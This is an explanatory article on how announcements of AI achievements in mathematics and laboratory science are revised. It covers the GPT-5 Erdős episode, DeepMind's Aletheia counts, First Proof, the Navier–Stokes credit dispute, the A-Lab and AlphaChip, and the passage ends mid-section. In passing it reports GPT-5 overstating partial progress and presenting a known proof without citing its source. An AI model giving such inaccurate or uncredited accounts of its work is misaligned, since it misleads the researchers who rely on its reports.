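# How early reports of AI capability milestones get revised and what forecasters should learn

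## Break a capability report into the separate claims it makes

A capability report is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done something, often for the first time, such as proving a theorem or breaking into a computer network. Companies publish these reports in blog posts and papers, researchers post them on social media, and journalists repeat them. Many are later revised, meaning that people change their view of what the report shows. Someone may find the theorem in an old journal, or learn that people did more of the work than readers supposed. Revisions can also be upward, because sometimes the result holds up and turns out to matter more than anyone first thought. Forecasters and policymakers usually have to act before these revisions happen, so it helps to know which parts of a report tend to be revised.

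### The ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff posted on X about a feat by the company's model GPT-5 involving the Erdős problems, the many hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues these problems on a website and marks each one, roughly speaking, as open or solved.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others, all of them open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a published solution.

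eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traces how the wording changed over about a week. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, began by calling the model "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" problem 339, using the quotation marks himself, by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, then reported ten problems that were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which turned a statement about a website's listings into a claim about mathematics and was the main source of the error.

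Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had amplified it apologized. Bubeck had also posted about "found" solutions, and deleted that post a day later, saying readers had misunderstood it. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, did not believe this, but the essay quotes Bubeck's longer explanation that the excitement was never about AI discovering new results on its own.

The claim that GPT-5 had done a good literature search survived. Bubeck, Weil, Sellke and eleven others described the search in November in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), in a section by Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, the mathematician who had first tried problem 339. The team gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of every problem marked open and told it to look for a solution despite the label. It found the solution to problem 339 on the first query. Erdős had posed that question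 in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, which would be tedious to search by hand. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 was in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The team saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. In the same reply that refuted the headline claim, Bloom called the searching "already useful and impressive enough".

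The November paper also reclassified Weil's eleven cases of progress as ten partial results and one corrected misprint in the statement of problem 1041.

### Six claims in one sentence

The strong reading of a report is the most ambitious meaning a typical reader takes from it. On the strong reading, Weil's sentence makes six claims: the output is correct, it answers the intended task, it is new, the machine produced it alone, the conditions were as implied, and the result matters. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and they need different kinds of checking.

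The October claim of correctness held up, since the papers do solve the problems. The paper behind problem 515 covers the case only if its definition of a certain class of functions allows them to drop to minus infinity at some points, and Sawhney and Sellke had to read closely to confirm that it does.

Whether an output answers the intended task depends on what people take the task to be. The researchers asked for references and got them, but much of the audience thought they had got proofs. The question itself can also be faulty. Problem 1041 was misprinted on the site, so even a flawless answer to that version would have answered the wrong question. For problem 750, a reference alone would not have been enough, because the paper GPT-5 found addressed a slightly different question. GPT-5 also supplied the short argument that connects the two.

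The report's claim of novelty failed for all ten problems. Bubeck and colleagues explain that, in practice, calling a problem "open" means that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. That is only weak evidence of novelty. Their paper also describes a case in which Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. After a series of faulty arguments, it gave them an elegant proof, which they took for a discovery. The mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years before. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though a fresh query to GPT-5 Pro did find the source. A model can therefore present old work without citing it, which is much harder to catch than old work with a citation.

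Autonomy comes in degrees. It describes how much of the work, and what kind, the AI does without human choices or repairs. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao sorted AI-assisted solutions of Erdős problems into four grades, any of which a headline could report as "AI solves". The most autonomous grade is short solutions that AI produces entirely by itself, mostly with standard techniques. The second is AI modifications of existing solutions, and the third is long exchanges in which the AI supplies key steps. The least autonomous is difficult papers that people write by mostly traditional means, with AI help on code, numerics or pictures. Tao observed that the more the AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be.

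Nobody seriously tried to solve many of the Erdős problems, so calling one "open for decades" can make its solution sound more important than it is. Tao cautioned that difficulty across the list varies by several orders of magnitude, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Of about 650 unsolved problems, Bloom later picked out 68 that seemed both significant and hard.

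A short post has room for all six claims. When GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728 in January 2026, Tao addressed autonomy, intended task and novelty separately and qualified each one. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the site's community had reconstructed it, and that "to the best of our knowledge" the literature did not contain it.

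### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

Understanding the claim about conditions requires a few terms. A model on its own answers a prompt. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent, in the simplest case, as a language model that uses tools in a loop without supervision. For example, it might search for a paper, read it, run a calculation and decide what to try next. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also uses "evaluation harness" to mean the separate system that runs a test and grades the answers. Because people use these terms loosely, Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify them.

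A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare systems. A score measures the model and its harness together, at a given budget. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark built from Bloom's 68 problems. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof in a formal language that a computer verifies step by step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch then let the same model try again with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five. Both figures are correct, but Epoch leaves the second out of the official score because the extra attempts ran under different conditions.

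The October search had conditions too. GPT-5 could use the internet, unlike the models on Epoch's benchmark. The team ran automated queries on many problems in parallel, some through internal OpenAI tools, and had GPT-5 filter the responses. They expected that ordinary ChatGPT would have done about as well on any single problem. Weil's post reported the ten successes but didn't mention that they came from a list with nearly 700 open entries, which readers need to know to work out a success rate.

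### Kinds of revision

"It was debunked" covers too many different events to be of much use. Six kinds are worth keeping apart:

- A retraction withdraws the report or the paper behind it. Weil's deletion of the October post is one.
- A correction changes a detail and leaves the main claim alone, as when eleven cases of progress became ten and a misprint.
- A narrowing leaves the result standing but reduces its scope, novelty or autonomy. Soon after the report on problem 728, the mathematician Carl Pomerance released a note showing that the methods of an earlier Pomerance paper also solve it, as Tao acknowledged.
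- A reclassification moves a result into another category without disputing what happened. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a separate list of unsolved mathematics, added the label "human + AI" for joint solutions that it had previously credited to humans.
- A confirmation is a check that the report passes. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and Dataconomy noted that Bloom was among those publicly supporting the result.
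- An upward revision finds that the accepted account was too modest. By late October 2025 the accepted account was that GPT-5 had only searched. The November paper added that it had also produced a new idea for problem 848, which settled the problem when combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site.

One report can be revised in several of these ways. OpenAI's staff withdrew the October posts, the finding was narrowed from solving problems to locating references, the count changed, and a result on problem 848 then raised the assessment slightly. Calling the claim "retracted" is accurate but leaves out the ten valid references.

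### Vintages, and why the first one differs from the last

A vintage is the state of a claim or figure as published on a given date. Economists use the word for national statistics, where the first estimate of a quarter's growth differs from the estimate published under the same name two years later. Bloom's list also has vintages. The table compares two published counts with the October 2026 snapshot in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

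| Date | Problems listed | Open | Resolved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 1,105 | 685 | 420 | Bubeck and colleagues |
| September 1, 2026 | 1,217 | 652 | 565 | Epoch AI |
| October 17, 2026 | 1,221 | 645 | 576 | Willems |

The number of resolved problems rose by 156 in a year, but the number of open ones fell by only 40 because the list itself grew by 116. The drop in open problems therefore understates how many were resolved. The way problems were labeled "open" also changed. By February 2026, the site was taking each problem's status from a community wiki that other people could update, so the label no longer depended on one person's reading, as Bloom explained in an online discussion with Stephan, Dillies and colleagues (2026).

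Outdated figures also stay in circulation. Months after the November recount, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* still gave the number of partial solutions as eleven.

First reports differ from later assessments partly because checking takes longer than announcing. A novelty claim can be refuted quickly if the right person reads it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning 2025 an undergraduate posted what looked like the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem, and within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős himself. Long proofs take more time to check. OpenAI's unit distance proof ran to 18 pages, and the later computer-checkable version took 1.2 million lines of code. Bloom also describes a stream of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read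 or will read.

The announcer often has a stake, too. OpenAI sells the model it was praising, and people who try a model on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so. Critics also have stakes. Demis Hassabis, who called the October post "embarrassing", runs Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. These stakes don't settle who is right. Bloom's objection was strong because anyone could check it by reading the ten papers.

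Qualifiers get lost in retelling, in corrections as easily as in announcements. The Decoder printed Bloom's "misrepresentation" as "misinterpretation", which shifts the fault from the writer to the reader. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". In fact, GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, and OpenAI's staff had overclaimed.

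These distinctions can decide how a forecasting question resolves. Such a question has a deadline and resolution criteria, the rules for settling it. Suppose one had asked in September 2025 whether an AI system would solve an open Erdős problem by the end of November. If the criteria relied on the status labels on Bloom's site, the literature search could have settled the question as yes. If they required a proof that nobody had published before, the ten references would not have counted, and forecasters would have been left arguing about problem 848 and the three commenters.

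## Check whether a mathematical result is correct, intended and new

Most reports of AI mathematics present a new proof, which is much harder to check than the ten references from October 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind checked hundreds of such answers that winter and published how many failed at each stage.

### What happened to 700 problems

Between December 2 and 9, 2025, researchers ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia combines Google's Gemini Deep Think model with a verifier, which checks whether a draft proof in ordinary mathematical prose looks sound. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them working outside their specialties, quickly cut these to 27. Specialists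 then studied the 27 closely and called in outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| New results the AI reached alone, as of February 5, 2026 | 4 |

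The 12 answers that nobody could grade were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 that people graded, 137 had fundamental flaws, so the verifier accepted about two bad proofs for every good one. This result comes from one agent in December 2025, and later systems may do much better, but it is a reason to give little weight to an announcement that a system checks its own work.

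The 50 answers that were valid but didn't solve the intended problem are more surprising. Some of the confusion came from ambiguous terms such as "convolution", which has more than one standard meaning. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site lays out. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but Erdős had misstated the problem in his own paper. Aletheia's solution was correct and far from trivial, but it didn't answer the question he had intended.

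One omitted condition affected whether Aletheia's answer to Problem 654 counted as a full solution. The question is whether, among any n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have close to n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing all the points on two perpendicular lines, so that every point has fewer than three-quarters of n different distances. This fully answers the question as Bloom's site then stated it. But elsewhere Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the construction. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that case too, but got it wrong. The team therefore credits it with solving only part of the problem.

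Experts can disagree even about whether a proof is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because the proof relied on "standard comparison theorems" for an important step and didn't spell them out. They argued but never agreed, so the paper uses the answer from a different run. Kevin Barreto, a team member, later wrote out a version that a computer could check.

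### From nine new results to four

The team at one point believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were both new and autonomous. The first public version of the paper, in late January 2026, counted five, and the third version, dated February 5, counts four. Feng and colleagues write that every reduction came from sorting out the literature rather than from a mathematical error.

The last result to be dropped was for problem 935, which concerns the "powerful part" of a number, the part made up of primes that divide it more than once. (The powerful part of 24 is 8.) Erdős asked, among other things, whether the powerful part of a product of three or more consecutive integers, starting with n, can exceed n² by an arbitrarily large factor. Aletheia used a classical equation, x² − 8y² = 1, to find infinitely many cases where n = 8y² and n + 1 = x². Both numbers equal their own powerful parts,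 so together they contribute slightly more than n². Aletheia then showed that the next number, n + 2, can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime, so the ratio of the product's powerful part to n² has no upper limit.

After the paper appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that this is almost the same as a question in problem 367. He had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on November 20, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. The team searched Aletheia's logs and found that it had never opened the page. The comment was too recent to be in the model's training data. Aletheia had very probably found the argument by itself, but van Doorn had found it first, so the team reclassified the result as an "independent rediscovery".

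If a theorem turns out not to be new, the count of new theorems falls by one, but estimates of what the agent can do should hardly change, since it produced the same proof with the same amount of help. People often quote the same number for both purposes.

A 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai had already answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark. Aletheia never opened that paper while reasoning, but it mentioned the sequel many times, and the team thinks the model had probably absorbed the answer in training. They call this "subconscious plagiarism". Problem 397 was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, and someone on a forum had called the question too easy. Two other AI systems used together had also solved it before anyone noticed the match.

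Aletheia also found five solutions that were already explicit in the literature. One, to problem 333, was in the 1977 paper that ruled out what had been claimed as the first autonomous solution, posted at Christmas. DeepMind's team could point to that paper so quickly because its agent had already found it.

The team says that none of the four remaining results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises once one knows the literature. Two of the four solve only part of a problem. Problem 1051 is a possible exception. It has some mild wider interest, and people and AI systems later generalized it together in a separate paper. The team calls its classification an upper bound on novelty and finds it plausible that people found all of these solutions years ago but never published them because they didn't seem important enough.

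These figures are easier to believe because they are mostly unfavorable to the company. They also account for the effort spent on failures, which announcements normally leave out. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" tend to include the successes but omit the hours people spend checking wrong proofs and searching for prior work. In this project, searching for prior work and working out what each problem really meant took the most time.

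### First Proof

One way to keep AI systems from reusing old solutions is to ask questions that nobody has seen. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians posed ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had answered but not published. They posted the questions on February 5, 2026, kept the answers encrypted while the public tried AI systems on the questions, and released the solutions about a week later. They could also explain what the questions meant, which reduced the risk of solving the wrong problem.

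Even so, a nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the eleven mathematicians, contained a sketch of a proof for the first problem, though the models failed to fill in its gaps. If specialists can't be sure that their own unpublished lemmas are new, a company's statement that a result is new "to our knowledge" deserves a fair amount of doubt.

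The organizers also ran AI models themselves. They got confident proofs of all ten problems, of which only the ninth and tenth were correct.

OpenAI did better, using an unreleased model. It posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of the six almost immediately. By February 20, when it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI no longer stood by its attempt at problem 2, citing the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct, and several others remained under review.

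Losing one answer out of six is about what people should have expected from Pachocki's wording. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right, about one in six will be wrong on average. The revision should surprise only people who read "six with a high chance" as "six solved".

OpenAI was also still training the model during the week of attempts, and newer versions solved problems that earlier ones had not. Although the rules disallowed human mathematical input, staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The company admitted that this was a "fast sprint" and not a properly controlled evaluation. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) likewise calls the February round an informal experiment, which the organizers used to design a stricter benchmark.

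### More manuscripts than anyone can read

First Proof involved ten problems, and experts needed days to vet the answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, all written by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them on October 7 because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

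The three withdrawals show only that the first serious error in the 722 manuscripts came to light quickly. They don't establish a low error rate, because no group of human referees could have read the other 719 in a day. Manuscripts in a collection like this can rely on each other, so one mistake can remove several at once. The number of manuscripts is also the wrong figure for counting results, since it is almost twice the number of problems. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in a public history file, which is good practice because it lets later readers see which version an early news story described.

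Even 372 is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model was given. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000. The company was therefore reporting progress, which can fall short of a solution, on roughly 9% of them.

Unchecked results also come from outside OpenAI. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to the main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026, and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution. These papers discuss 717 named open problems, of which 510, or 71%, are labeled "fully resolved". An AI model assigned the labels from what the authors wrote about their own work, and Jin and colleagues say that nobody verified the mathematics for the study, so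 the 510 figure counts claimed solutions. DeepMind's experience suggests that many of these proofs could be correct, but that a good number of the problems could still turn out to have been solved before.

### What a computer can check

Machine-checked proofs, like those that Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark requires, partly solve the reading problem. In Lean, one of the formal languages for such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. The kernel would reject a proof with a sign error like the one in October. People no longer have to read a hundred pages of argument to know that the argument works, but they still have to read the formal statement.

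Translating a mathematical statement into Lean can change its meaning. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula copied carelessly from a paper can therefore mean something different from the original, and may be much easier to prove. Lean also lets authors leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or add their own axioms. A built-in command lists every axiom and placeholder the proof relies on, so checking for these takes seconds.

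*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Terence Tao co-wrote, separates whether a formal proof is valid from whether it captures the intended problem, whether it is new and how people and machines arrived at it. A proof assistant's kernel can check only the first. Feng and colleagues concluded that formal verification would not have helped with any of their own difficulties, which were mostly misread problems and forgotten papers. They add that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits what an AI system can build on when it works formally from the start.

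OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 show that a claim can be revised even when the proofs stand. Each result came with a Lean certificate, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary by the technology company noze. The original text of OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* introduced the results as solutions to problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". A later wording, which the website Human Progress reproduces, drops the mention of a decade and says only that each one "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". Some mathematicians were also unhappy with how OpenAI handled the release, and Scientific American ran the headline *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A Lean certificate doesn't address this kind of complaint,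 because the formal statement doesn't include the problem's history.

### Navier–Stokes: the proof stood and the credit didn't settle

In September 2026 OpenAI solved a far more famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether their solutions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, because the speed of a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a machine-checked version.

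The machine check settled almost at once that the proof was correct, but not whether it solved the right problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, published an official description with four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would count. Statements A and B say that smooth motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that it can break down when a smooth force acts, and OpenAI proved those two. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, judged the proof apparently eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". So the official problem had a solution in September, but the proof didn't show whether a fluid can break down when no outside force acts on it.

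The most bitter argument was about credit. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released several closely related results, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The two had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI.

Buckmaster had three reasons for suspicion. First, he and Alpöge were trying to reach the prize problem by way of a smooth outside force, and "almost nobody else I know of was working on it", as Live Science quotes him. Second, OpenAI began its own effort on September 1 after hearing rumors that apparently concerned the pair's work. Third, the pair had spent months putting unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone of it. He did allege,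 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for a competitor.

OpenAI agrees that the rumors prompted its effort. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that it contacted them to offer a joint announcement recognizing their priority. It credits them with the first result on the Euler equations with an outside force, whereas its own Euler result involves no outside force. After seeing the pair's papers, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different".

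OpenAI's account of the data also changed. The company first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Later it told reporters that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. The second statement is firmer but covers only those two months. That period includes the weeks that matter most, because the pair had their machine-checked Euler proof by August 22, but it leaves out anything they typed in the spring.

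The available evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI took anything. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that nothing proves the pair's private work trained the model. OpenAI also says that it gave all four official statements to different groups of agents. If so, the agents would have been given the version with an outside force even without a tip. But this account comes from the company itself, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of an unreleased model. The rumors alone were also useful, because hearing that a rival has solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it that week.

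Both teams' work owes a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who were in neither group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the two had spent years building breakdowns out of an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and the layers together produce the breakdown. But the combined force came out rough, which the prize rules don't allow. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

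The dispute does not affect whether the theorem is true, so it would not matter to a forecaster who had asked only whether an AI system would produce a correct proof of an official statement. But a forecaster who had asked whether AI would solve the problem "independently" would have had to work out what that word meant, and might not have had the records needed to tell whether it applied.

### A working order for checking

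The order below puts quick checks and those that can end the inquiry first.

1. Write down the exact statement that the proof establishes, with the date and version of the report. A name such as "problem 654" or "Navier–Stokes" is not enough.
2. Find out who or what checked the proof. A machine check is best. After that come outside specialists who put their names to a verdict, then the announcer's own experts, and a long way behind them an AI system reading its own prose. If there is a Lean file, have Lean list the assumptions.
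3. Compare the statement with the place where the problem first appeared, and with anywhere else its author posed it. If an old problem falls to a very short argument, suspect a missing condition.
4. Look for earlier solutions, and allow more time for this than for anything else. Search for the mathematics itself, since the old paper may not use the problem's name. Look at neighboring problems, comment threads and competition questions too, and ask a specialist.
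5. Ask how many problems the system tried, how many of the reported results solve a problem outright, and how many depend on one another.
6. Treat credit as a separate question. Find out whose method the proof extends, what the developers had heard before they started, and whether outsiders can inspect any of the records.
7. Check again after a week and after a few months. Keep the old count next to the new one, with a note of why it changed.

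## Check whether a laboratory or engineering result is a discovery

A laboratory claim can stand for years before its published version changes, even when specialists doubted it in the first weeks, because checking it is slow. A mathematician who doubts a proof can start reading it the same day, but checking a new material requires a sample, or at least the raw measurements. Checking that a design method beats older ones requires running the older ones again, and biologists have to repeat experiments on living cells or viruses. If the claim is in a journal, the editors may then hold their own inquiry.

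### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, introduced the A-Lab, where robots make inorganic powders. Their paper in *Nature*, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature, robotic arms mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If less than half of the product was the target compound, another algorithm suggested a different recipe.

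The problem was the X-ray evidence. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged, and software identifies a powder by fitting the patterns of candidate materials to the measured one. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it used patterns simulated from predicted structures. Those predictions give each element its own positions in the crystal. In real powders, two metals often share the same positions at random. The resulting disordered material can have a pattern much like that of the predicted compound, and it may be one that chemists have known for decades.

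Chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London soon raised this problem. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues examined 43 products, 41 made by the robot and two that people obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples, and concluded that none was new. They judged the automated fits unreliable and thought many of the supposed discoveries were probably disordered versions of known materials.

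The journal's correction came more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley team reports that it refitted the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 successes and found four more inconclusive. The team dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%. The paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel", which Szymanski and colleagues say meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

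The critics' figure of zero and the team's figure of 36 measure different things. Szymanski and colleagues counted the targets the robot made, and accepted a partially disordered version of a target as a success. The critics counted materials that were new to chemistry, which the corrected paper no longer claims to have found. The 63% success rate is still useful for forecasting the progress of robotic laboratories, although many samples contained prominent byproducts and only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their targets, but it should not be used to forecast the discovery of new materials. The corrected paper's entry in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a one-line summary that gives the A-Lab's old figure of "41 novel compounds".

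### Google's chip layouts

The dispute over Google's chip-layout method was about whether older methods would have done as well, not whether its layouts were usable. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and their positions affect its speed, size and power use. Google trained a model to place these blocks using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The paper reported that in under six hours the model produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all the main measures.

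Much of the evidence came from Google's confidential chip designs, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. A group at Google that included the researcher Satrajit Chatterjee argued in its own paper that older methods did better. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it fell short of the company's standards.

Google released code for the method in January 2022. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who had written a favorable commentary on the original paper for *Nature*, then led an outside group that rebuilt the missing pieces. The group tested the method on public chip designs against commercial software and simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. In 2023 it reported that the older approaches usually did at least as well. That September *Nature* retracted Kahng's commentary and attached a warning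 to Google's paper.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that Kahng's group had not tested Google's method properly. They wrote that the group had skipped pretraining, in which the model practices on other chips first, had used much less computing power, and had stopped training too soon. The objection about pretraining is the hardest to judge, because the notes released with Google's own code had described results without pretraining as comparable to the published ones.

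*Nature* ended its investigation in September 2024 without retracting the paper. It removed the warning and added an addendum. Google released a pretrained model, named the method AlphaChip and said it had used the method in three generations of its AI chips.

That record is good evidence that the layouts are fit to manufacture. It is much weaker evidence that the method beats well-tuned older ones, because outsiders can't run the older methods on the same chips. A forecasting question about whether companies would use AI to lay out commercial chips would have a clear answer by now, but one about whether reinforcement learning outperforms other methods would still be in dispute.

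### What the co-scientist had already read

Critics accepted the answer that Google's AI co-scientist gave to a biology problem, but asked how much of it the system had received in advance. Google introduced the co-scientist in February 2025 as a group of agents, built on Gemini 2.0, that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent about a decade trying to learn how certain stretches of DNA, which travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles, reach so many different species. Penadés tried the co-scientist on this problem. DNA that moves between bacteria can make them more dangerous or harder to treat.

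The group had an answer it had not yet published. The DNA builds its own particle shells and fits them with tails from many different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. After two days, the co-scientist returned five hypotheses with this one at the top. The BBC reported that AI had taken two days to solve a superbug problem that took scientists years.

*New Scientist* then reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title already said that this family of DNA elements steals virus tails to spread. The 2023 paper lacked the last step. The researchers then thought the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, and later learned that the elements can also pick up tails outside it. Penadés told the magazine that everything "was already published, but in different bits".

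The result is valid but narrower than the headlines suggested. The full answer wasn't public, and the co-scientist did combine earlier findings into the right hypothesis and rank it first. But comparing two days with ten years is misleading, because the system started from findings that had taken the group much of that decade to produce. The ten years also included experiments to show that the answer was true, which the co-scientist did not do.

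A similar dispute has begun over viruses that Samuel King and colleagues generated with a genetic language model. They posted their work in September 2025, and *Science* published it in the summer of 2026. In December, *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argued that the viruses are not really novel. The essay compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of the same one, giving it that poem's opening line and then admiring the result as original. It appeared more than a year after the work was first posted, although a specialist could have asked on the first day what was in the training data.

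### A study whose data nobody could vouch for

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an unnamed American company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for proposing new materials. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Random assignment is the best way to separate a tool's effect from other differences between teams, so the study looked like stronger evidence than almost anything else on AI and research. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, publicly praised it.

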